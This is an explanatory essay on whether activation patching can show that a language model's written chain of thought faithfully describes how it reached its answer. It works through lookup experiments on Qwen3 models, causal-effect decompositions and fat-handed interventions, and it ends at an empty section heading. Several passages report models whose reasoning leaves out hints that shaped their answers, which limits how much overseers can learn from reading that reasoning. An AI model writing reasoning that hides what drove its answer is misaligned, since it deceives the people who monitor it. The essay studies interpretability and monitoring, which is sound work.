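# When activation patching supports the claim that a model's reasoning is faithful

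## What activation patching does and what "faithful reasoning" means

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's internal computation affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and then writes them over the corresponding numbers while the network processes a second input. If the output changes, the overwritten numbers affected it, at least for that pair of inputs. Researchers have mostly used the method to locate where language models handle facts and small, well-defined tasks. More recently, some have applied it to the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. That text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers call it faithful if the account is correct. Whether patching can show this depends on how the models work and on what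 "faithful" means.

### How a language model gets to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Under "greedy" decoding, it always picks the token with the highest logit.

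Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute those scores in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of computation supply the additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a simplified form:

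residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. For example, the activation at layer 8 on the word "Louvre" is a single list of numbers, usually a few thousand long.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and a stated step is one intermediate result within it. Later positions can draw on both the step's tokens and the original question through attention. Information from the prompt can therefore reach the answer by two routes, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) writes as P → C → A, from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and P → A, straight from the prompt to the answer. The architecture doesn't force the model to use the first route, and both can operate at once.

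### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with two short prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A model that knows its landmarks completes the first with "Rome" and the second with "Paris". To find out where it handles the landmark, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in". This is the donor run.
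2. Store an activation from that run, say the residual stream at the landmark's last token after layer 8.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in". This is the recipient run.
4. Overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the stored one, and let the later layers carry on from there.
5. Read the answer, and see whether it has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Repeating this for other layers and positions gives a map of where the swap matters.

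The choice of prompts largely determines what patching locates. A single activation can encode several things, for instance that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the swap should leave the rest roughly unchanged. If the donor prompt were the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the patch would locate where the model stores the language. A patching result is always about the difference between two runs, and Heimersheim and Nanda caution that it doesn't support claims about kinds of prompts the researcher didn't try.

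Patches on reasoning follow the same pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes running a model twice on the same question, with instructions to reason step by step in the donor run and to give only the answer in the recipient run. The experimenters copy the activation from one token of the chain of thought into the last prompt position of the recipient run, at the same layer, and change nothing else. Decoding is greedy, so any change in the answer must come from the patch. This establishes what the copied activation can do in a run with no written reasoning, but not what it did in the donor run.

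### Measuring the effect

Some patches change the answer outright, but many only shift the model's preference, and a measure should register that too. The common choice is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Call the Louvre run "clean", since its answer is the one the patch is supposed to bring back, and the Colosseum run "corrupted". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, then put the logit differences of the three runs on a common scale:

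patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Louvre prompt) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted (Colosseum prompt) | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched (Colosseum prompt, Louvre activation) | 14 | 12 | 2 |

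The effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. The patch recovers three quarters of the gap, and the model now gives "Paris" the higher probability.

This measure can give a false positive. Suppose another patch wrecks the computation, so that both logits drop to 5. The difference is now 0 and the effect is (0 − (−4)) / 8 = 0.5. On this scale the patch has restored half of the clean behaviour, although the logit of "Paris" has fallen by half. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem and advise checking the individual logits as well. They still trust the logit difference more than probabilities, because layers add to the residual stream, and an addition there adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Effects can also fall below 0 or above 1, which Zhao reads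 as a sign that the patched activation interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation.

### Which way to copy

The example copied a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run, and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the clean answer. The two tests can give different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed an output.

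If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A recovers the answer, and corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still produces the answer. A model that works out a sum in its chain of thought and also recalls the total from training would resemble this second case. Corrupting the stated step might leave the answer unchanged even though the step could have produced it.

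Ablation and steering are closely related to patching. Ablation removes an activation's information by replacing the activation with zero, an average or a randomly drawn value. Steering adds a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, to an activation.

### Causing an answer and justifying it

An adult asked for 4 + 7 recalls the answer from memory. If asked to show the working, the same adult can write "7 + 3 = 10, one left over, 10 + 1 = 11". These steps are correct and prove the total, but the adult didn't use them to get the answer. A child who doesn't know the sum by heart might write the same steps and actually use them to reach 11.

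The two pages look the same, but a slip would have affected the two answers differently. If the child had written 7 + 3 = 9, the total would probably have come out as 10, while the adult would still have written 11. Anyone can check from the page whether the lines justify the answer, but whether they caused it is a fact about the writer, and finding out requires some knowledge of how the answer would have changed if the lines had been different. Patching is attractive because it offers a way to make that sort of change inside a model.

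*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an analysis of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"). When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. A model can therefore recite a textbook method that differs from the one it used. The comparison with a chain of thought is imperfect because this explanation came after the answer and could not have caused it, whereas a chain of thought comes first and could.

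### What "faithful" adds

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: altering a step would alter the answer. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a step with its negation, the step was irrelevant.
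- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt that the text never mentions.
- Completeness: the text discloses all the critical causes of the answer.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

The last condition, soundness, is better left out of the definition. A model that adds wrongly, and writes down the wrong addition it used, has described its reasoning correctly. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can reason incorrectly, yet they go on to call the four conditions jointly necessary.

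Completeness needs a limit too, because no readable text could list every multiplication in a transformer. Barez and colleagues ask only for a correct causal abstraction, a simpler causal account that leaves out low-level detail but gets the important causes and their relations right. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the mathematics of that idea and uses it to treat patching, ablation and steering within one framework.

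Researchers still disagree about how much a chain of thought can leave out and count as faithful. A popular test plants a hint in the prompt and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this happened close to 90% of the time for the small model gemma-3-4b-it with 16 attempts. When the hint was in metadata or in black squares marking the answer, extra attempts made little difference. Some of the omissions therefore seem to come from compressing the reasoning, but far from all of them.

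Faithfulness is also separate from whether the answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a kind of case in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is right, but the written steps are not the ones the model used to reach it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across datasets and models.

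An improvement in accuracy from writing out the reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues note that some models solve more problems when they can produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. Extra tokens allow a model to do more computation regardless of their content. A gain in accuracy from a chain of thought could therefore come from the added computation, the content of the steps, or both.

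Careful reading doesn't settle which steps affect the answer either. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps changed the chance that a model would reach its eventual answer. In one geometry problem, two steps both began by raising the possibility that the model had made an error. The first didn't change the chance, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a sign error.

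### Why people want to know

Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main proposals for monitoring more capable systems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, point out that such monitoring is only as good as the link between the stated reasoning and the computation behind the answer. If a model writes down a step and then computes its answer without using it, the step doesn't explain the answer. A monitor doesn't need perfect faithfulness, and Barez and colleagues accept that it can still catch bad intentions if some trace of them appears in the text. But an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the text learns much less if the text had little to do with the answer.

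People already rely on such text. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it labeled 21.7% of them as having methods or safety arguments that depend on the reasoning being faithful. In a random sample of 100 papers, a human annotator rejected that label for ten, so the figure may be too high, but even half of it would be more than 100 papers.

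In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues named activation patching among the methods that could ground written reasoning in a model's internals. A researcher would find the activations tied to each stated step, swap or ablate them, and see whether the answer changes. The 2026 revision keeps the proposal and says a positive result would establish a "causal" chain of thought, whose steps have corresponding activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer. That is close to a dependence claim, the claim that on ordinary runs the answer depends on the content of a stated step. Faithfulness is the stronger claim that the written reasoning correctly describes how the model produced the answer. Barez and colleagues don't think patching alone can establish faithfulness. They wrote in 2025 that patching can reveal which steps influenced an answer but doesn't guarantee that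 the words match the computation, and that the intervention itself may unintentionally shift meanings inside the model.

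## From a patching result to a claim about reasoning: the argument and its premises

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane designed an experiment in which every patch has a predicted outcome. They had small language models solve lookup problems step by step, changed one intermediate result inside the model, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new result. In the larger of their two models, it usually did. But a claim about how the model reasons without intervention requires several further assumptions, and the experiment is simple enough that they can be stated explicitly.

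### The lookup experiment

Each prompt lists facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about things with made-up names, then asks a question that takes two to six lookups, or hops, to answer. An invented two-hop example is: "The guard of Zorvan is Melk. The friend of Melk is Tibra. The friend of Dasko is Ulmen. Who is the friend of the guard of Zorvan?" The model writes "Step 1: Melk", "Step 2: Tibra" and "Answer: Tibra". It can't have learned this answer in training, because the names don't mean anything outside the prompt.

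For the donor run, the experimenters change one fact in the prompt to make Dasko the guard of Zorvan. The model now writes "Step 1: Dasko" and ends with "Ulmen". The experimenters store the residual stream at the "Dasko" tokens. The recipient run uses the original prompt, in which Melk is the guard. There, they overwrite the residual stream at the "Melk" tokens with the stored one, at a single layer, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. The visible text still reads "Step 1: Melk". If the model works out the rest from the patched step, it should answer "Ulmen", since this prompt also includes the fact about Dasko's friend.

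Under the flip-to-target criterion, only "Ulmen" counts as a success, and any other new answer counts as a disruption. A patch that merely damages the computation could produce many wrong answers, but it would rarely produce the predicted one.

The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, were:

| Intervention | Result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% flip to target | Whether the answer follows the step |
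| Write the same activations over a random other position | 11.3% flip to target | Whether the location matters |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write its reasoning afresh | 83% flip to target | How many flips are achievable |
| Patch after the model has given its answer | 0% flips | Whether the procedure produces flips by mistake |
| Patch in a name from another problem that is absent from this prompt | 1–15% answer with that name | Whether the model simply repeats whatever name the patch contains |
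| Replace the name in the written text | 88.2% flip to target | What a test without patching would find |

The step patches changed the answer to something other than the target in at most 19% of cases. Their effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because information from the step had already reached later positions.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat 83% as an upper bound and say the step patch reaches about 96% of it, but the patch's rate of 76.9% is only 93% of that bound. The text edit's rate also exceeded the bound. On matched cases, 111 flipped only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch. The two interventions change different things, so neither rate is simply the right one.

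Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every depth. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate was 54.8% overall, and fell from 68.4% on two-hop problems to 29.7% on six-hop problems. Part of this fall may come from the design. The last step states the answer, so a flip there only requires the model to copy a name, and last steps make up half of the patches on two-hop problems but a sixth on six-hop problems. This can't explain the whole fall, because if last steps and earlier steps each had the same flip rate at both depths, last steps would have to flip about 126% of the time to produce these figures.

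The choice of runs matters too. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what such a filter does on arithmetic tasks. They recorded how often a model's answer changed appropriately after an intervention. For the model GLM-5.3, this rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among correctly answered tasks than among all tasks. They show that the gap always equals

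Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where C is 1 if the original answer was correct and A is 1 if the answer changed appropriately. The filter therefore inflates the rate whenever a model responds better on the problems it gets right. It can't have made much difference for Qwen3-4B. Even if none of the excluded runs would have flipped, the rate would be only about 8 points lower. For Qwen3-1.7B the same worst case brings 54.8% down to about 26%, so its results describe the problems that it can solve and may not hold for the rest.

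### Four premises

These numbers suggest that when Qwen3-4B solves a lookup problem by itself, its answer usually depends on the names in its written steps. That is a dependence claim about ordinary runs. But every flip happened in a run that someone had altered, and getting from the altered runs to the ordinary ones takes four premises:

1. The patch reached the answer only through the step.
2. It worked through computation that the model uses on ordinary runs.
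3. The rest of the mechanism stayed as it was.
4. The variable that the patch changed is the content that the text states.

If all four hold, the answer depends on that content on ordinary runs. If one fails, the experiment can mislead in either direction. It can produce a flip although the model doesn't normally depend on the step, or no flip although it does. In the Zorvan example, this could happen as follows:

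| What goes wrong | Misleading flip | Misleading absence of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| The patch also acts by a route outside the step | The donor activation already contains "Ulmen", and the model copies it without looking anything up | The patch also damages the later lookup, and the model answers with a third name |
| The patch sets off computation that ordinary runs don't use | The model normally takes its answer straight from the prompt, and consults the step only when the two conflict | The conflict activates a checking process that brings back "Tibra" |
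| The patch alters other parts of the mechanism | The patch weakens the direct route from the prompt, which would normally have settled the answer | Later layers compensate for the change and still produce "Tibra" |
| The patched variable isn't the stated content | The activation holds a fact's position in the prompt, not a name, and the model follows the position | The model keeps a second copy of the name elsewhere and uses that |

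Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it affects the outcome through something other than its target, as in the top row. The experiment's controls cover only part of the table. One control, patching in an absent name, shows that the model doesn't just repeat the donor's step. But it counts only answers that match the donor's name, so it wouldn't detect a donor activation that already contained the final answer.

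A particular worry is that the patch creates a conflict between the step and the prompt. The recipient's prompt leads to Tibra, while its patched step leads to Ulmen. A flip to Ulmen shows that the model follows the step when the two disagree, but on an ordinary run they agree, and the model might get the answer from either.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuroscience example in which an intervention changed more than its target. When researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing gets worse immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse for a while and then recovers. Silencing the region also disrupts the circuits downstream of it, so the immediate effect overstates the region's own contribution. In language models, ablation can instead understate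 a component's contribution. After researchers ablate an attention head, which moves information between positions, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss, and the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

A low score must therefore be interpreted as carefully as a high one. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) copied activations from a run without a chain of thought into the reasoning tokens of a run with one. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the answer, compared with the same patch at other tokens chosen at random. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several pieces of background knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model's answer followed the patched step in 76.9% of lookups.

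Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a near-zero score at one layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model bypassed its reasoning. It may have read the reasoning at an earlier layer and moved the information to other positions. This explains well why the effect vanishes after layer 20 in the lookup experiment, but it's less convincing for a model that scores zero at every layer. The choice of task probably explains more of the difference between the two results. A model can answer many StrategyQA questions from what it learned in training, but not the lookup problems. The score is also zero by definition if both patches have very small effects, or if the random patch does at least as much damage as the other patch.

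Earlier steps can also hide the effect of later ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much corrupting a step and cutting off the chain there reduces a model's preference for its answer. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be small either because the model relies little on that step or because the steps before it were already enough.

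### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of changing a fact in the prompt is the change in the answer when everything after the fact can also change. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the fact changes but the written reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when we keep the original prompt and replace only the reasoning with what the model would have written given the changed fact.

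Let x be the original prompt and c the reasoning it produces, and let x′ and c′ be the changed prompt and its reasoning. If p(x, c) is the probability of some answer given a prompt and a chain of thought, then

total effect = p(x′, c′) − p(x, c)

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The same definitions work for logit differences. Suppose that in the Zorvan problem the logit of "Ulmen" minus the logit of "Tibra" comes out like this:

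| Guard according to the prompt | Guard according to step 1 | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melk | Melk | −4 | Tibra |
| Dasko | Melk | −2 | Tibra |
| Melk | Dasko | +2 | Ulmen |
| Dasko | Dasko | +4 | Ulmen |

The total effect is 8, the direct effect 2 and the indirect effect 6. Both routes have some influence, but only the route through the step is strong enough to change the answer by itself. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching to measure the indirect effect and describes the total as the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

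That sum is correct in the table because the two influences add up. It fails when they interact. If the model answers "Ulmen" when either the prompt or the step points to it, changing one is enough to produce that answer, and each route seems to account for the whole effect. If it answers "Ulmen" only when both do, changing only one has no effect, and neither route seems to matter.

In the lookup experiment, the prompt-fact patch comes close to measuring a total effect, and the step patch comes close to measuring an indirect one. The difference between their results (83% and 76.9%) is about 6 percentage points, but this could greatly understate the direct effect if either route alone can determine the answer. Measuring the direct effect would require changing the fact while holding the written steps fixed, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane didn't do.

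### What a result can support

A single patching result can back up claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. This edit changes this metric.
2. These tokens matter.
3. This step's content matters.
4. The text describes the process.

The claim about an edit and a metric needs only enough data and a clear statement of what the experimenters averaged over, not any of the four premises. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a patching score as an average over stated ranges of inputs and interventions. The 76.9% is an average over the steps of correctly solved lookup problems, and a different mix of problems or donor names could change it. The reported margin of ±2.8 points matches a calculation that treats the 851 patches as independent, but they come from at most 224 problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

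Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' score tests whether the reasoning tokens matter by comparing damage at those tokens with damage elsewhere. A positive score doesn't show what the tokens contributed, which could be a particular intermediate result or just the fact that reasoning had taken place. The flip-to-target criterion improves on this because it requires the answer to follow the new content in a predictable way. Meeting it is evidence that a step's content matters, though only as far as the premises hold.

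Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call their flip rate "causal faithfulness", but it doesn't measure whether the text describes the model's internal computation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use "load-bearing" for text that constrains what the model writes next and reserve mechanistic faithfulness for text that reflects the internal computation.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why results so often end up supporting claims that are too strong. They sort questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

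- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one, and patching gives evidence at the level of interventions. According to Joshi and colleagues, it can show that changing a set of components is sufficient to shift the output on average over some set of prompts. It doesn't show that those components were necessary, or that no others could have produced the shift. In the Zorvan problem, a flip shows that putting Dasko into step 1 is enough to get "Ulmen", but not that the model would have missed "Tibra" without step 1.

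Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read more strongly than the method could justify. They blame loose vocabulary more than bad experiments. For example, "encodes" can mean that a researcher can read information out of an activation, or that the model uses that information.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims about a single prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a model with greedy decoding. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt, change one activation and read off the new answer, whereas a doctor can't undo a treatment and treat the same patient again on the same day. The difficulty is choosing what to change. "If step 1 had been different" could mean that the text had contained a different name, that the activation at layer 8 had come from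 the donor run, or that the prompt had contained a different fact. These changes can lead to different answers. Joshi and colleagues do say that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed, and the four premises supply part of that model.

### When the text leaves out what shaped it

Even if a dependence claim is certainly true, the reasoning may not be faithful. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The model writes three steps that favor B, never mentions the professor, and answers B. With different steps, it would have answered C. The answer therefore depends on the content of the steps, and a patch that shows this could satisfy all four premises. But the steps favor B because of the professor's opinion, and a reader couldn't learn that from them.

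Patching the steps won't reveal the omission either, because the hint is in both the donor and recipient prompts. An experimenter has to vary the hint to find its influence.

Zaman and Srivastava did this in three small models, using the formulas for direct and indirect effects. They took chains of thought that a model had written in response to a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave each one to the model with the original prompt, which contained no hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the reasoning still raised the probability of the hinted answer on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in metadata that gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the answer. A chain of thought can therefore carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

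Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of the mentions. Some of the texts counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it, which weakens this evidence.

They take the result as a defense of chains of thought, since a text that transmits a hint's influence isn't just a story made up afterwards. That is a good argument against calling the text irrelevant, but it doesn't help someone who reads the text to find out why the model chose B. A monitor needs to know about the professor regardless of whether the omission counts as incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

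How often models leave out such influences varies a lot. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 comparison of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

### Does the answer have to go through the text?

Many tests count reasoning as faithful if the question influences the answer only through the chain of thought, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026) defines it in roughly this way. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) had already argued that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct account of the model's reasoning.

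A chain of thought can be an accurate record of a model's reasoning even if changing the text would not change the answer. If a question is easy, the model may work out the solution before it writes anything. That computation then determines the answer directly, and the chain of thought records it.

Even if a model's answer depends entirely on its written reasoning, that reasoning may not be faithful, because the answer could depend on the text in a way that readers can't see. A model might write that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words encodes a different argument, that the answer is A because of C. All the influence would pass through the text, but the argument readers see would not be the one that led to the answer.

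nostalgebraist also questions whether passing these tests is even desirable. Imagine that a machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France, and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You get your voice back just in time to name the main language of Paris. If you answer "French", the test counts you as unfaithful, because your answer doesn't follow from "your" reasoning. Something similar can happen in the lookup experiment. The recipient's prompt still gives Melk as the guard of Zorvan, so a model that ignores the patched step and answers "Tibra" is right about the prompt. Some of the missing flips could be sensible corrections.

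In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, a bias in the prompt changed the model's answer, and the reasoning changed to suit that answer without mentioning the bias. The post wrongly said the reasoning stayed about the same, as nostalgebraist later acknowledged. If anything, the correction helps the argument that the scheme isn't sufficient, since here too the bias could have influenced the answer through misleading text.

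The best reply is to test dependence on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without writing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. A longer sequence has to continue through the tokens it writes, as nostalgebraist also points out. On such problems, the text can't be an accurate record of reasoning that the model had already finished, because the model couldn't have finished without writing it. The text can then be faithful only if the model depends on it as a whole, although a particular step could still be redundant.

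Results from Jia and Mu fit this reply. They changed a number or an operation in one step of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B-IT then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math problems, most of which are easy for it, and in 64.5% of cases on harder, multi-step arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B showed the opposite trend in the lookup experiment, where its flip rate fell with depth. But it couldn't have relied on memorized answers for even the shortest lookups, so the number of hops isn't a clean measure of how much it needs written reasoning.

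Flip to target partly answers the objection about hidden arguments, which choosing hard problems does not. If a model relied on C, replacing B with something else shouldn't move the answer to exactly what the new B implies. This only works if the patch changes B and leaves any hidden content alone, but an activation copied from another run could easily contain both. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also don't report how often the two Qwen3 models get the lookup problems right without written steps, so it's unclear whether the problems are hard enough to require them.

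## Fat-handed interventions: patches that change more than the stated step

Suppose a doctor gives one group of patients a new drug and gives another group nothing. The drug does nothing for the illness, but the treated patients recover faster because being treated makes them expect to get better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a placebo case like this to show that changing one thing and seeing another follow isn't enough to establish that the first caused the second.

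A patch can mislead because the activation copied from another run may contain more than the name in a written step, and something else in it may change the answer.

### What counts as an intervention

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward set out four conditions that a manipulation has to meet before its results can show that X causes Y. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote them. In plain words, with the drug as X and recovery as Y:

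1. The manipulation causes X to change. The doctor's patients do take the drug.
2. It overrides X's usual causes. Patients don't decide for themselves whether to take the drug.
3. Every causal route from the manipulation to Y goes through X. The placebo effect breaks this condition.
4. The manipulation is statistically independent of anything else that affects Y by a route outside X. A doctor who gave the drug only to the healthiest patients would break this condition.

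A fat-handed intervention is one that breaks the third condition, like a thick finger pressing two piano keys at once. Baumgartner and Gebharter define the term slightly more narrowly, as an intervention that influences the effect along two or more routes. Their definition would exclude the placebo case, where no route runs through the drug, but the mistaken conclusion is the same.

In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup experiment, X is the name in the step, Y is the final answer, and the patch is the manipulation. It is easy to keep the patch independent of other causes because, with greedy decoding, the patch is the only difference between the patched and original runs.

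The patch only partly overrides the step's usual causes. It replaces everything at one layer and position, but lower layers have already passed the original name, "Melk", to later positions, and higher layers can copy it from the prompt again. These traces make a flip less likely, so they can hide a real effect but can't explain the flips that did occur.

The condition about routes is harder to meet. Overwriting the residual stream at a position copies in everything the donor run had computed there. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a narrower patch, which replaces the output of one attention head at one position and lets the other heads and the MLPs run as usual. This copies less, but the output of a single head can still encode several things.

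### An answer stored next to the step

Consider an invented model that answers a yes-or-no question after writing one step. Let c be the step's content, which is 1 if the step supports "yes" and −1 if it supports "no". Let r be an answer that the model has already worked out from the prompt and stored in the same activation, with the same coding. The model then gives

answer = sign(0.2c + 1.0r)

where a positive sum means "yes". On the original run, c and r are both 1. In the donor run, a changed prompt makes both of them −1.

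| What the patch replaces | c | r | 0.2c + 1.0r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| The whole activation | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | No |
| Only the step's content | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Only the stored answer | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | No |

Patching the whole activation produces the answer the experimenter predicted, so it passes the flip-to-target test. But the step's content accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.4 shift in the sum, and wouldn't have changed the answer by itself. Observing the model on ordinary runs wouldn't reveal this either, because c and r come from the same prompt and normally agree.

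Real activations can carry information about the answer that the text doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* notes that an activation from a chain ending in a wrong answer can still produce the right one when patched into a direct-answer run, so the activation must contain something that the chain's written conclusion doesn't reflect. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses the same setup.

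However, that experiment took its activations from late layers (27, 29 and 31 of the 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B). The lookup patch was at layer 8 of 36, where a stored answer is less likely because an activation there can draw on only eight layers of computation, even if it uses information from earlier positions. To store the final answer at the first step of a six-hop problem, the model would have to do the five remaining lookups within those eight layers. It might manage this by doing some of them in parallel, but that would be much harder than storing the answer to a two-hop problem. At the last step, the stated name is the answer, so there is nothing separate to store.

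The experiment's controls rule out some kinds of stored answer:

- Random position: writing the same activations over another position rarely produced the target. This rules out a stored answer that the model would pick up from anywhere. It doesn't rule out one that later positions look for at the step, because the control moves c and r together.
- Unrelated donor: this control counted only answers that matched the name in the donor's step, so it would have missed a stored answer. Scoring the same runs again for the other problem's final answer would be a cheap partial test. It would only be partial because the model may rarely output a name that its prompt doesn't contain.
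- Patching after the answer: this control has no bearing on what the activation contains.

The best evidence against a stored answer comes from changing the name in the written text, which copies nothing from a donor run. In the invented model, this edit would change c but not r, so the answer would stay the same. If stored answers caused most of the flips in the lookup experiment, many problems should have flipped under the patch but not under the text edit. Only 14 did, about 2% of the patch's flips. The invented mechanism is therefore probably rare in Qwen3-4B on these problems, although the patching results alone wouldn't have shown this.

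A better choice of donor could separate c from r without any text edit. In the Zorvan problem, the original donor prompt makes Dasko the guard and leaves Ulmen as Dasko's friend. Suppose the experimenter also changes the friend, so the donor prompt reads "The friend of Dasko is Tibra." The donor's step is still "Dasko", but its final answer is now "Tibra", the same as the recipient's original answer. If the patch still produces "Ulmen", the model must have used the step to look up the friend in the recipient's prompt, since "Ulmen" was not the donor's answer. This is equivalent to setting c to −1 and keeping r at 1, but it doesn't require knowing how the model encodes either. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane don't report a comparison with such a donor.

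*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses a related control, a "shuffled-token" donor that follows the same rule as the normal donor and has the same number of examples but contains different, randomly chosen tokens. Any effect that remains with this donor must come from something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens, such as the rule. The paper also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if the normal patch does better than both controls. For lookups, a shuffled donor would catch flips caused by a general feature of reasoning steps rather than by the name.

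### Steps are made of activations

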